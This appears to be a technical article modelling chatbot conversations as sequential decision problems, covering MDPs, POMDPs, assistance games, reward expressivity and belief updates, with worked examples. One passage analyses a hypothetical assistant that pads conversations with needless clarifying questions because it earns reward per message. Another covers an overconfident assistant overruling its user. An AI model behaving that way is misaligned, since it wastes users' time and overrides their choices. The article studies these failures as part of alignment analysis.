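# Formal models of human-AI dialogue as sequential decision problems with user utility

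## Conversations as decision processes and the terms needed to describe them

Researchers often describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot as a sequential decision process, a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. They specify the situations that can arise, the messages either side can choose, the probabilities of what follows each message, and a number for how good the outcome is. Engineers first used this approach to decide how automated enquiry systems, such as those that look up flights, should respond. It is now also used for chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained to continue text. Adding a second number for the user's benefit allows researchers to compare what an assistant's training rewards with what the user gains from the conversation.

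From here on, the user is the person and the assistant is the chatbot. A turn is one message from either of them, a round is one message from each, and the history, $h$, is the full transcript up to a given turn.

### One exchange in formal terms

Suppose a user types "How do I delete a table?" The table could be in a text document or a database, so the assistant asks which. The user replies that it is in a document, and the assistant gives the instructions.

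The state, $s$, is everything that, together with the next message, determines the probabilities of what happens next. In this example the conversation history is enough, so the state before the assistant's first message, $s_0$, is just the vague request. An action, $a$, is a message the assistant can send. A real assistant has an enormous number of possible messages, but the example needs only three: ask which table, explain documents, and explain databases. *Reward-free Policy Imitation Learning for Conversational Search* (2023) reduces a search system's actions to two: asking a clarifying question, which continues the conversation, and returning a result, which ends it.

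Suppose seven in ten users who send this request mean a document. If the assistant asks, nine in ten users reply and one in ten leave, whichever table they had in mind. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and the chosen message $a$. After the question, the probability is 0.63 (0.7 × 0.9) for the reply "document", 0.27 for "database" and 0.10 for the user leaving.

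A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, assigns a probability to each possible message in each situation. For example, one policy might explain documents straight away, while another asks a question first and answers according to the reply. Language models usually sample their text, so their policies are random in practice. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) defines a policy as a map from the initial prompt and the current state to a distribution over replies.

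To compare policies we need user utility, $U$, which is the value of the outcome to the user minus the burden of the conversation on the user. Suppose the right instructions are worth 10, wrong instructions or none are worth 0, and dealing with a question reduces utility by 1. Explaining documents immediately then has an expected $U$ of 0.7 × 10 = 7, while asking first has 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Asking first is better, and would remain so as long as fewer than eight in ten users meant the same thing.

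The subtraction matters because a longer conversation does not always produce a better result. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks in which an assistant with access to a lot of information helps people whose preferences and constraints are not in the system. Language models had longer conversations than human assistants did and reached much worse final decisions. The reward in those tasks depended on the quality of the final decision. The $U$ defined here also subtracts for the user's time, so the shortfall in $U$ would if anything be larger.

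The general name for a running total of this kind is the return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In the example the question earns −1, the right answer earns 10, and with $\gamma = 1$ the return is exactly $U$. Discounting can change the decision. With $\gamma = 0.85$ the expected return from asking falls to 0.85 × 9 − 1 = 6.65, and the immediate guess wins. Many models of conversation leave discounting out because conversations end anyway: in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) the user accepts or rejects a proposal within a fixed number of turns, and rewards are undiscounted.

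The assistant objective, $R$, is the quantity the assistant maximises or was trained to maximise. Like $U$, it is usually a return, but it has its own rewards $r_t$ and need not mathematically equal $U$.

### Four models

A **Markov decision process** (MDP) is a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor, with the state visible to the decision-maker. Its defining assumption is the Markov property, that once we know the present state and action, earlier ones add nothing to the prediction:

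$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The best achievable expected return from each state, $V^*(s)$, then satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

In the example, without discounting, $V^*(s_0)$ is the largest of 7 (explain documents), 3 (explain databases) and 8 (ask).

*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a **controlled Markov process** as an MDP without the reward and the discount factor, which leaves the triple $(S, A, P)$. For conversations, the triple describes how users react to messages but not whether those reactions are good, so one can attach $U$ and $R$ to the same triple and compare the policies that are optimal under each. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) calls the triple a "controlled Markov decision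 process" and adds goals instead of rewards, such as eventually reaching one state and visiting another at the next step.

In a **partially observable MDP** (POMDP), the decision-maker sees the state only through noisy or incomplete observations. A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations $o$ and their probabilities in each state. The decision-maker keeps a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states it cannot see, and updates it as observations arrive. We write $\theta$ for the user's goal. In the example, the assistant starts with $b(\text{document}) = 0.7$, and the user's reply raises this to 1. *Conversational Agents* (2022), a survey, explains that dialogue research moved from MDPs to POMDPs because a system cannot be certain of the user's goal, of what the user last said (speech recognisers make mistakes), or even of the dialogue so far. Typed text removes most of the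 recognition errors, but the goal is still uncertain, so researchers still use POMDPs. In *AcCoRD* (2026), for example, an agent shops, books travel or writes code for a user who has a goal and a list of preferences, and it has to work from the user's messages and a partial view of its environment.

The difference between an MDP and a POMDP is smaller than the names suggest. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* gives each simulated user a profile that the agent never sees, which looks like a POMDP, yet calls the model an MDP. This is valid if the state is the whole history. The hidden profile then enters the model only as an average over the users who could have produced that history, just as the 0.63 above averages over what people meant.

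A **stochastic game** has two or more players, each with its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on all the players' actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953, with players who move simultaneously. Chat fits the turn-based kind better. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* describes turn-based games as those in which each state belongs to one player and only that player chooses there. If one player owns all the states that offer a choice, the game is an MDP. When both sides choose, $a$ is the assistant's message and $u$ is the user's, and their policies are $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$ (H for human).

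### Where the idea came from, and what it assumes

The standard reference on this subject is Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*. They claimed that any dialogue system is a sequential decision process, with a state space, a set of actions and a strategy (their word for a policy). Treating the system as an MDP requires two further assumptions, one about transitions and one about costs.

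The Markov property assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption can easily fail if the state contains too little information. For example, a state that held only the latest message, "document", would not show whether the user wanted to delete a table or insert one, which affects the chance that a given answer satisfies the user. Using the full history as the state guarantees the property, but how much of the transcript the state needs is a separate question.

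Under the cost assumption, the cost of a conversation is the sum of the costs of its steps, each depending only on the state and action at that step. If a third clarifying question irritates people far more than the first, a fixed cost of 1 per question is wrong, but adding the number of questions asked so far to the state fixes this. A single satisfaction score for the whole conversation is harder to split into per-step costs.

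These assumptions let researchers use existing algorithms. Levin and colleagues first estimated from data how users behave, then used the resulting simulated user to train a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves by trial and error, on an air travel information task. The strategy it found resembled one that several research groups had designed by hand. This is decent evidence that the method can recover sensible behaviour, but weaker evidence of how the strategy would work with real travellers, because the algorithm was trained on a simulated user.

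### Who decides

Each of these models must specify whose choices are optimised. The three ways to do this are easiest to understand as versions of one game with different parts held fixed.

If we hold the user's policy fixed, the assistant decides and the user is its environment. A round takes the history $h$ to $h' = (h, a, u)$, and the transition function is simply the user's behaviour:

$$P(h' \mid h, a) = \pi_H(u \mid h, a).$$

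*Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) models conversation in the usual way. The state is the conversation so far, ending in a human message, and the action is the language model's reply. The human's response then produces the next state.

If we hold the assistant's policy fixed instead, the user is the decision-maker and the chatbot is the environment. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) models repeated prompting as an MDP of this kind. The actions are prompts, the language model's outputs produce the next state, and in reasoning tasks the reward is 1 if the output reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. *GenCtrl* (2026) describes a similar setup in terms of control theory, where the user's inputs are the controls that steer a generative model.

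The switch adds choices that the assistant's version of the problem treats as fixed. Our user could have opened with "How do I delete a table in a document?" If the extra words lower $U$ by 0.5 and the assistant answers correctly at once, $U$ is 9.5, which is higher than the assistant could achieve from the vague opening.

In the remaining case, neither side's policy is fixed. Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues argued in *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game* (2015) that MDPs and POMDPs suit dialogue only if the user's behaviour does not change over time and both sides work together towards the user's goal. The first condition is doubtful for anyone who uses an assistant daily. People who learn that the assistant always asks a clarifying question may stop being precise, or may start spelling everything out to avoid the question. Either change would alter the 0.7 in our example.

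The experiment used a guessing game in which two simulated players each tried to discover the other's secret number through a noisy channel. Players trained with Q-learning, which treated the opponent as part of a fixed environment, never learned to ask for confirmation, even when they misheard 40% of messages. Players trained with a method that solves for both players at once asked for confirmation more often as the noise increased. The comparison is uneven, however, because the joint method learned from dialogues generated with a hand-written policy that already asked for confirmation when in doubt, while the Q-learners had to discover the move by playing each other. The argument for modelling dialogue as a game rests more on the two conditions than on this result.

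### Not knowing the user's utility and not maximising it

It is common to say that an assistant "does not share" the user's objectives. The phrase covers two different situations.

In an assistance game, the assistant tries to maximise the user's utility $U$ without knowing what it is. Formally, $R = U$, $U$ depends on a parameter $\theta$, and the assistant's policy can depend on $\theta$ only through what the assistant observes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this model, in which the human and the assistant receive the same reward but only the human sees $\theta$. Because their goals don't conflict, the best pair of policies is well defined, and the paper proved that finding it reduces to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker and $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals.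 The assistant only needs to keep track of the current state and its belief about $\theta$. More recent work keeps this structure, including *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which has the two players learn over repeated interactions.

The user still counts as a player even when nothing is in dispute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that treating the human as only part of the environment leaves out the human's incentive to teach, for example by accepting a slightly worse result now to reveal more about the goal. For any fixed human policy, however, the assistant's side becomes an ordinary problem of finding the best reply, which is how *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines a best response. *AssistanceZero* also reports that a few earlier studies handled around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, in small grid worlds, whereas a user of a general chatbot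 could want far more things.

In the other situation, the assistant may know $U$ fully but maximises a different reward, $R \neq U$. We can then predict the assistant's behaviour using an MDP with reward $R$, and calculate $U$ separately to see how the user fares. If the user also responds strategically, the model becomes a stochastic game in which the players have different utilities.

An assistant that maximizes its own reward $R$ can look the same to the user as one that maximizes the user's utility $U$. Suppose an assistant earns one point for every message it sends and already knows that the user means a document. Answering at once gives $R = 1$ and $U = 10$. Asking a needless question first gives $R = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ and $U = 0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$, so the assistant asks. A user who replies sees the same question and the same correct answer as they would from an assistant that maximizes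 $U$ but doesn't know what the user means.

The two assistants behave differently if the user names the document in the opening message. An assistant that maximises $U$ then has no reason to ask, and $U$ rises from 8 to 10, ignoring any utility lost to the extra words. The assistant that earns points per message still asks, and $U$ stays at 8 if users react to the question as before. Better inference about the user's wishes would not help in that case, because the assistant never lacked information. Only a change in $R$, or in what the user tolerates, would make a difference.

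Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this second case little weight. In economics, they write, an employee has desires of their own, whereas in AI misalignment arises entirely from the information gap, because if we could characterise the correct reward function, we could program it in. But a developer might know quite well what its users want and still choose to train on session length. In practice an assistant may have both a training signal that differs from $U$ and uncertainty about the person it is talking to, in which case the formal model needs a hidden $\theta$ as well as two separate utilities.

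## What counts as the state, a turn and a reward

The table-deletion example was short enough for the whole transcript to serve as the state. In a longer conversation, the modeller has to decide how much of the past to keep in the state, how much text counts as one action, and when the process stops. A sum of per-turn rewards also may not be able to express what the user prefers.

### When the transcript is enough

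Using the whole transcript as the state guarantees the Markov property with respect to earlier messages. But the user's next reply may also depend on things outside the transcript, such as their mood, an answer they just found in another browser tab, or a session with the same assistant last week. The transcript determines the probabilities of a particular user's next reply only if no such factor affects it.

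In the example, nine in ten users answered the clarifying question. Suppose two thirds of users are unhurried and always reply, while the other third are in a hurry and reply only seven times in ten. Asking is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 with an unhurried user and 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 with a hurried one. An immediate guess is worth 7, so guessing is better with hurried users. An assistant that could tell who was in a hurry would average about 8.33. An assistant that sees only the transcript does best by asking everyone, which averages 8.

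So an MDP over transcripts still finds the best policy among those that use only the transcript, as long as the mix of users stays the same. If more than two thirds of users were in a hurry, asking would be worth less than 7 and the assistant should guess. With returning users, a state that begins with today's first message isn't Markov, even as an average over users, because last week's transcript also helps to predict today's replies. Adding the old transcripts to the state would fix this but lengthen the state.

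The state is already far too large. With 10 distinguishable messages per side and 5 rounds, a conversation has 10 messages, so there are $10^{10}$ possible transcripts. If the user writes first, the assistant has to choose a message in

$$10 + 10^3 + 10^5 + 10^7 + 10^9 = 1{,}010{,}101{,}010$$

different situations. A company with a million logged conversations would have seen at most one in a thousand of the situations that come just before the assistant's last message. And real users have many more than 10 things they can say.

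### Smaller states

Suppose a rule $\sigma$ compresses each history $h$ into a smaller state $z = \sigma(h)$. The compression loses nothing needed to choose the best message if, for every message $a$, any two histories with the same $z$ give the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next $z$. In practice, nobody can check this for every pair of histories, so designers rely on judgement and test the result.

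One approach is to choose a few features by hand. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for NJFun, a telephone system that helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. They called the full transcript an "obvious but impractical" state and replaced it with seven features:

- whether the system had greeted the caller
- which fact it was working on (the activity, the place or the time of day)
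- how confident the speech recogniser was, or whether the caller had confirmed or rejected what it heard
- whether the system had a value for that fact
- how many times it had asked
- whether the recogniser was listening for a restricted or an open answer
- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call

Only 62 combinations of these features could occur. In 42 of them, the designers left a choice between two actions, such as whether to ask an open or a more directive question, or whether to confirm an answer or move on. That gives $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, candidate policies.

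Singh and colleagues collected data by having 54 AT&T employees call a version of NJFun that made these choices at random. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting what happened in the 311 dialogues, then computed the best policy. When 21 other employees tried that policy, the share of dialogues in which the system searched with exactly the right three facts rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold). Callers' own ratings did not change significantly. The main comparison was with random choices among sensible actions, rather than with the best hand-designed system.

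The results also suggest that the seven features left out the caller's experience with the system. Each caller had six tasks. On the first two, completion fell from 66% to 55%, which could be chance, while on the last four it rose from 46% to 69%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the learned policy suited people who had already practised. None of the features recorded earlier calls, so the model did not distinguish a first call from a sixth.

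They also checked how well the state predicted results. For each of 1,000 random policies, they compared the model's predicted value with the average reward in the training dialogues that happened to follow that policy. The correlation was 0.31, and 0.5 for policies with more than ten matching dialogues. This is some evidence that the state captured how callers respond, but the predicted values and average rewards came from the same 311 dialogues, so the test is not very demanding.

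A written summary is more flexible, because nobody has to list the relevant features in advance. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* allows the state to be either the whole dialogue or a summary. For an assistant that calls other software, for example, the state can be the user's original request plus a summary of the results so far. But the summary may omit something that affects the next reply. If it omits that the user rejected a suggestion, the assistant may repeat it.

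*Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the text of a conversation with a vector. An embedding model turns each conversation into a list of numbers, and conversations with similar meanings get similar lists. Small models trained on existing conversations predict how the vector changes from turn to turn and how much reward each vector is worth. When the assistant has to reply, a language model proposes several candidates, and SCOPE simulates what might follow each one by predicting vectors, without writing the messages.

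In tests on 100 opening messages, with five turns per conversation, SCOPE earned more reward with one second of planning per turn than ordinary tree search did with about 70 seconds. Ordinary search is slower because it has to generate the text of each simulated conversation. Looking further ahead helped up to a depth of about four turns. But a language model played the user, and the two rewards were harmlessness and the total length of the user's replies. Neither is $U$, and people may write long replies because the assistant keeps misunderstanding them. The experiment therefore shows that SCOPE can plan quickly for a given reward, but not that users would be better off.

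Chen and colleagues prove that planning with vectors picks the same reply as planning with text if the embedding and the learned models meet certain assumptions, which may not hold in practice. Their embedding came from Llama Guard 2, the same model they used to score harmfulness. Such a vector may well keep the information that matters for safety but lose other details, such as which word processor the user has.

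### One token, one message or one step

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats the next token as the action. The state is the text in the model's context window, and each transition adds the chosen token, with no randomness. The latest token alone wouldn't work as a state because it omits too much of the earlier text.

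This model describes how the assistant writes a single message. The user never replies, so the model cannot represent a later turn. We could add the user's replies between the assistant's tokens, but then the process would include text that the assistant doesn't control. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, point out that training then has to wait for the user to respond, and that the algorithm has to trace a reward at the end of the conversation back through thousands of tokens.

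If the action is a whole message, the user's reply is part of the transition, as in the table-deletion example. This is the natural choice for studying how one message affects the next.

Many training methods use whole messages but leave out the next state. In this setup, called a contextual bandit, the assistant sees a prompt, gives one reply and receives a score, and then the problem ends. If the score covers only the immediate result, explaining documents is worth 7, explaining databases 3, and asking the user −1. An assistant trained on these scores would never learn to ask, even though asking is worth 8 over the whole conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* explains that human raters also find it very hard to choose between an answer and a clarifying question without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does next.

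A one-step problem can take later turns into account if the score already includes them. Jiang and colleagues use the function

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \text{expected return after sending } a \text{ in state } s \text{ and following policy } \pi \text{ from then on},$$

which they estimate from logged conversations. They prove that if a new policy scores at least as well as $\pi$ on $Q^\pi$ in every state, it does at least as well over whole conversations.

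However, $Q^\pi$ is defined on the assumption that the assistant's later behaviour stays the same. Suppose the current assistant asks its question but then explains documents whatever the user says. Asking is worth only 0.63 × 10 − 1 = 5.3, so guessing is the better choice in the one-step problem. If a user has already replied "database", the better choice is to explain databases. Once the assistant has learned to do that, asking is worth 8, but by then it may have stopped asking, and the new logs would contain no conversations that show this higher value. Jiang and colleagues discuss this gap in the data and suggest varying the assistant's behaviour while collecting conversations, for example its tone and the length of its replies. This variation makes $Q^\pi$ harder to estimate, because the conversations no longer come from $\pi$.

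### How a conversation ends

The value of a question depends on how much of the conversation is left. If the assistant can send only one more message, asking is worth −1 and guessing 7. With two messages left, asking is worth 8. A model with a fixed number of turns therefore needs the turn number in its state. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* does this by giving each step its own set of states. Fixed lengths make policies easy to compare, and SCOPE's test conversations all ran for five turns. However, real users often leave as soon as they have an answer.

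The alternative is to end the dialogue in an absorbing state, which the process never leaves. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the process can enter this state after the user's message, either because the user has nothing more to say or because an outcome such as a purchase has occurred. The assistant can also end the dialogue, as NJFun did by saying goodbye after giving its results and asking for feedback. In the token-level model, an absorbing state marks the end of a single message, which comes when the language model produces a stop token or fills its context window.

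If the user leaves with a fixed probability $q$ after each round and gets nothing after leaving, the calculation is the same as for a user who never leaves, with a discount factor of $1-q$. In our example, the 0.9 chance of a reply multiplies the later 10 just as $\gamma = 0.9$ would. But the modeller chooses $\gamma$ in advance, while an irritating message can make the user more likely to leave, so a model of the user's choices has to include the reasons people leave.

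Without discounting, the conversation has to end eventually or the return may be infinite. If an assistant earns one point per message and nine in ten users stay after each message, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. If users never leave, the return is infinite for every policy that keeps talking, so it can't be used to rank these policies.

Silence is harder to model because a user who closes the window may have found the instructions useful or given up, and the transcript is the same in both cases even though $U$ differs by 10. Jiang and colleagues attach an outcome signal to each user message, but this solves the problem only where there is something like a sales record of what happened.

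### Can per-turn rewards express what a user wants?

If the state is the whole transcript and the conversation always ends, the answer is yes for any utility that depends on the transcript. The model can give no reward until the end and then give $U$. NJFun used a reward of this form, with 1 for a completed task and −1 otherwise. We can also spread the reward over the conversation. Let $\Phi(h)$ be any estimate of how well things are going after history $h$, with $\Phi = U$ at the end, and set

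$$r_t = \Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so without discounting the total is $U$ minus a constant, and the best policy is unchanged. Chan and colleagues use this property to divide a reply's score among its tokens.

The difficulty arises when the state contains less information than the transcript. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend on the state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on the rest of the history. They considered three ways to say what someone wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (here, complete conversations). For each, they proved that there are cases no such reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

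A preference about apologies shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant has made a mistake and has two messages left. The user wants exactly one apology, in either message, but the state records only which message comes next. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rewards for apologising in the first and second message, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the rewards for not apologising. The two acceptable conversations total $a_1 + n_2$ and $n_1 + a_2$. The two unacceptable ones, with two apologies or none, total $a_1 + a_2$ and $n_1 + n_2$. Both pairs add up to $a_1 + a_2 + n_1 + n_2$, so the acceptable conversations can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting only rescales the second reward, so it doesn't change this result. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples with the same structure, where the acceptable policies are those that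 choose different actions in two states.

Whether a reward can express "apologise at most once" depends on whether the acceptable conversations must be equally good or only better than the rest. A reward of −1 per apology gives totals of 0, −1, −1 and −2, so all three acceptable conversations score higher than the one with two apologies, but an assistant that maximises this reward would never apologise. If the user regards the three acceptable conversations as equally good, no reward works, because any reward that gives them equal totals also gives that total to the conversation with two apologies. Abel and colleagues use an example with this structure to make the same distinction for policies.

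We can repair "exactly once" by including in the state whether the assistant has already apologised. A first apology then earns 1 and any later apology −1, so the total is 0 for no apologies, 1 for one and 0 for two. A reward machine, a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far and sets the reward accordingly, works in much the same way. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce some rankings of policies that ordinary Markov rewards cannot. We could avoid the problem altogether by letting rewards depend on the full history, but Abel and colleagues doubt that an algorithm could learn such rewards, because the number of histories grows quickly with their length.

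Some preferences can't be expressed as a reward, however much we add to the state. A user might want an assistant that would refuse to show the conversation to a third party. If no third party ever asks, an assistant that would refuse and one that would agree produce the same transcripts, so they have the same expected return. A preference for random behaviour is another example. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If all three moves are optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too. The same argument applies when the state is the full transcript, provided the other player's behaviour stays fixed.

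### The axioms behind user utility, and incomplete preferences

All of this assumes that a single number $U$ can represent the user's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that it can if preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms. Here a gamble is a probability distribution over whole conversations, such as the one a policy produces.

- Completeness: for any gambles $X$ and $Y$, the user prefers one of them or is indifferent.
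- Transitivity: a user who likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
- Independence: if the user prefers $X$ to $Y$, they also prefer a coin flip between $X$ and $Z$ to a coin flip between $Y$ and $Z$, and likewise for any other odds.
- Continuity: if $X$ is better than $Y$ and $Y$ is better than $Z$, some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$.

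The user then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected $U$. The scale and the zero point are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility in the table-deletion example by ten would not change any decision. Writing $U$ as a sum of rewards that depend only on a smaller state also requires that the user's ranking of what could happen next not depend on how the conversation reached that state. The apology preference breaks this condition, because the user welcomes an apology only if there hasn't been one already.

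Completeness is probably the easiest axiom to doubt. Someone choosing between a thorough answer and a short one may care about both depth and ease of reading but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this in an assistance game. The user has two utilities, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and can compare options only when one is better on both. When forced to choose anyway, the user applies a weight $w$ to the first utility and $1-w$ to the second, and $w$ varies randomly from one choice to the next.

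Suppose the thorough answer scores 8 for depth and 3 for ease, while the short one scores 5 and 7. The user picks the thorough answer when $3w > 4(1-w)$, that is, when $w$ is above about 0.57. If $w$ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens about a quarter of the time. An assistant that assumes a single utility would treat those choices as mistakes. If one answer scored higher on both depth and ease, the user would always pick it, so these apparent mistakes occur only when the user has to trade one for the other.

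In their game, the assistant can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or let the user decide. An assistant that is certain it knows the user's single utility, and believes the user makes mistakes, never lets the user decide because it expects that this could only make things worse. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can therefore lead an overconfident assistant to overrule a rational user. Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting users say that two options are incomparable, and giving the assistant a vector of utilities. They prove that letting a rational user decide is then never dominated, meaning that it is never worse than both acting and doing nothing on every utility at once.

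They also argue that present alignment methods are flawed from the start because raters usually have to pick one of two answers. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, since it covers only an assistant with no uncertainty about the user, and one that is unsure may still defer. How much harm forced choices do in practice depends on how often people face options they cannot rank, which has to be measured in experiments with real users.

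Vectors of rewards would also help with some of the problems in the previous section. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a vector of Markov rewards that picks it out. For "apologise exactly once", one reward could add 1 for each apology, with a minimum total of 1, and another could subtract 1 for each apology, with a minimum total of −1. But when the rewards conflict and the user has set no minimums, there may be no single best policy, only many policies that each do better on one utility and worse on another.

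## How an assistant infers what the user wants

Suppose a single utility $U$ describes what the user wants, and the assistant tries to maximise it but can't see the goal $\theta$ on which it depends. The assistant has to estimate the goal from the user's messages and decide when it knows enough to answer. Researchers first worked this out for telephone systems, which also had to guess what the caller had said.

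### Tracking the goal

Jason Williams and Steve Young set out the standard model in *Partially observable Markov decision processes for spoken dialog systems* (2007). They divide the hidden state into the user's goal $\theta$, the user's latest act $u$ (what the user really said), and a record $d$ of the dialogue, including which facts the user has confirmed. The record is hidden because it depends on what the user really said. The system observes only $o$, the speech recogniser's output.

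After the system sends message $a$ and observes $o'$, it replaces its old belief $b$ with a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(\theta',u',d') = k\,P(o'\mid u')\,P(u'\mid \theta',a)\sum_{\theta}P(\theta'\mid\theta,a)\sum_{d}P(d'\mid u',\theta',d,a)\sum_{u}b(\theta,u,d).$$

Each term has its own job:

- $P(o'\mid u')$ is the recognition model, the probability of this output if the caller said $u'$.
- $P(u'\mid\theta',a)$ is the user model, the probability that a caller with goal $\theta'$ would say $u'$ in response to $a$.
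- $P(\theta'\mid\theta,a)$ allows the goal to change, for example when the system tells the caller that a flight is full.
- $P(d'\mid u',\theta',d,a)$ updates the record.
- $\sum_u b(\theta,u,d)$ is the old belief with the caller's previous act summed out, since the record already contains whatever still matters about it.
- $k$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Keeping a full belief lets weak evidence accumulate. Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Boston or Austin, and the recogniser's output is twice as likely if the caller said "Boston". The belief in Boston rises to 2/3. If the caller repeats the city and the new output favours Boston by the same ratio, the belief rises to 4/5. A system that throws away any result below 75% confidence would discard both results and still consider the two cities equally likely.

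Williams and Young compared the POMDP with other designs on a small simulated task in which callers bought tickets between three cities. When the recogniser made no errors, the POMDP did about as well as a system trained as an MDP, which acts on a single best guess. The POMDP's advantage grew as errors became more common. It also did better than hand-written strategies and than MDP systems that used the recogniser's confidence score one turn at a time. These results show that tracking uncertainty helps when the system has a reasonable model of its callers, but not how well the POMDP would cope with callers who behave differently from that model.

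The task was small because exact solutions quickly become impossible to compute. A plan has to specify what to do now and what to do after every possible reply. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and one question with two possible replies. With no questions allowed there are 2 plans. If the assistant can ask up to $n$ questions, the number of plans is

$$N_n = 2 + N_{n-1}^2,$$

because the assistant can give either answer or ask, and then needs a plan for each reply. This gives 6 plans for one question, 38 for two, 1,446 for three and 2,090,918 for four. Exact algorithms can discard plans that are never the best, but in realistic problems far too many remain. The number of goals is a separate difficulty. A booking system that needs ten facts, each with a hundred possible values, has $10^{20}$ possible goals to track.

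Several approximations made the model usable. Williams and Young used a point-based method, which finds good plans for a sample of beliefs and uses the best of those plans for any other belief. In *Scaling POMDPs for Spoken Dialog Management* (2007), they planned with a summary of the belief, mainly the probability of the most likely value for each fact. The Hidden Information State model, which Young and colleagues described in 2010, groups goals that the conversation hasn't yet distinguished. For example, before the caller mentions a city, the system can treat all destinations as one group.

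These approximations can discard useful information. If the summary includes only Boston's probability of 0.6, the system can't tell whether Austin has the other 0.4 or fifty cities share it. "Boston or Austin?" is a good question only in the first case.

### One question or two

In the table-deletion example, every reply was accurate. Suppose instead that replies can be wrong, perhaps because the user misreads the question. The user wants A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The right answer gives the user a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0, and each question reduces that utility by 0.1. Each reply names the user's goal correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the other replies.

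If the assistant answers at once, it should choose A, and the expected $U$ is 0.6. If it asks and the user replies "A", Bayes' rule gives

$$b(A\mid\text{"A"}) = \frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1} = \frac{0.54}{0.58}\approx 0.931.$$

If the user replies "B", then

$$b(B\mid\text{"B"}) = \frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.1} = \frac{0.36}{0.42}\approx 0.857.$$

This is Williams and Young's update for a fixed goal, with misreading and misrecognition combined into a single error rate. The assistant should give whichever answer the user named. It is then right with probability 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9, so asking once has an expected $U$ of 0.8.

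Suppose the assistant always asks twice. The probability that the user wants A and says "A" both times is 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486, and the probability that the user wants B and says "B" both times is 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.324. If the replies disagree, they cancel out and the belief returns to 0.6, so the assistant answers A, which adds 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108 to the probability of a right answer. The total is 0.918, and after subtracting 0.2 for the two questions, $U$ is 0.718.

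| Policy | Probability of a right answer | Expected cost of questions | Expected $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A at once | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Ask once and follow the reply | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Ask again only if the first reply is "B" | 0.918 | 0.142 | 0.776 |
| Always ask twice | 0.918 | 0.200 | 0.718 |

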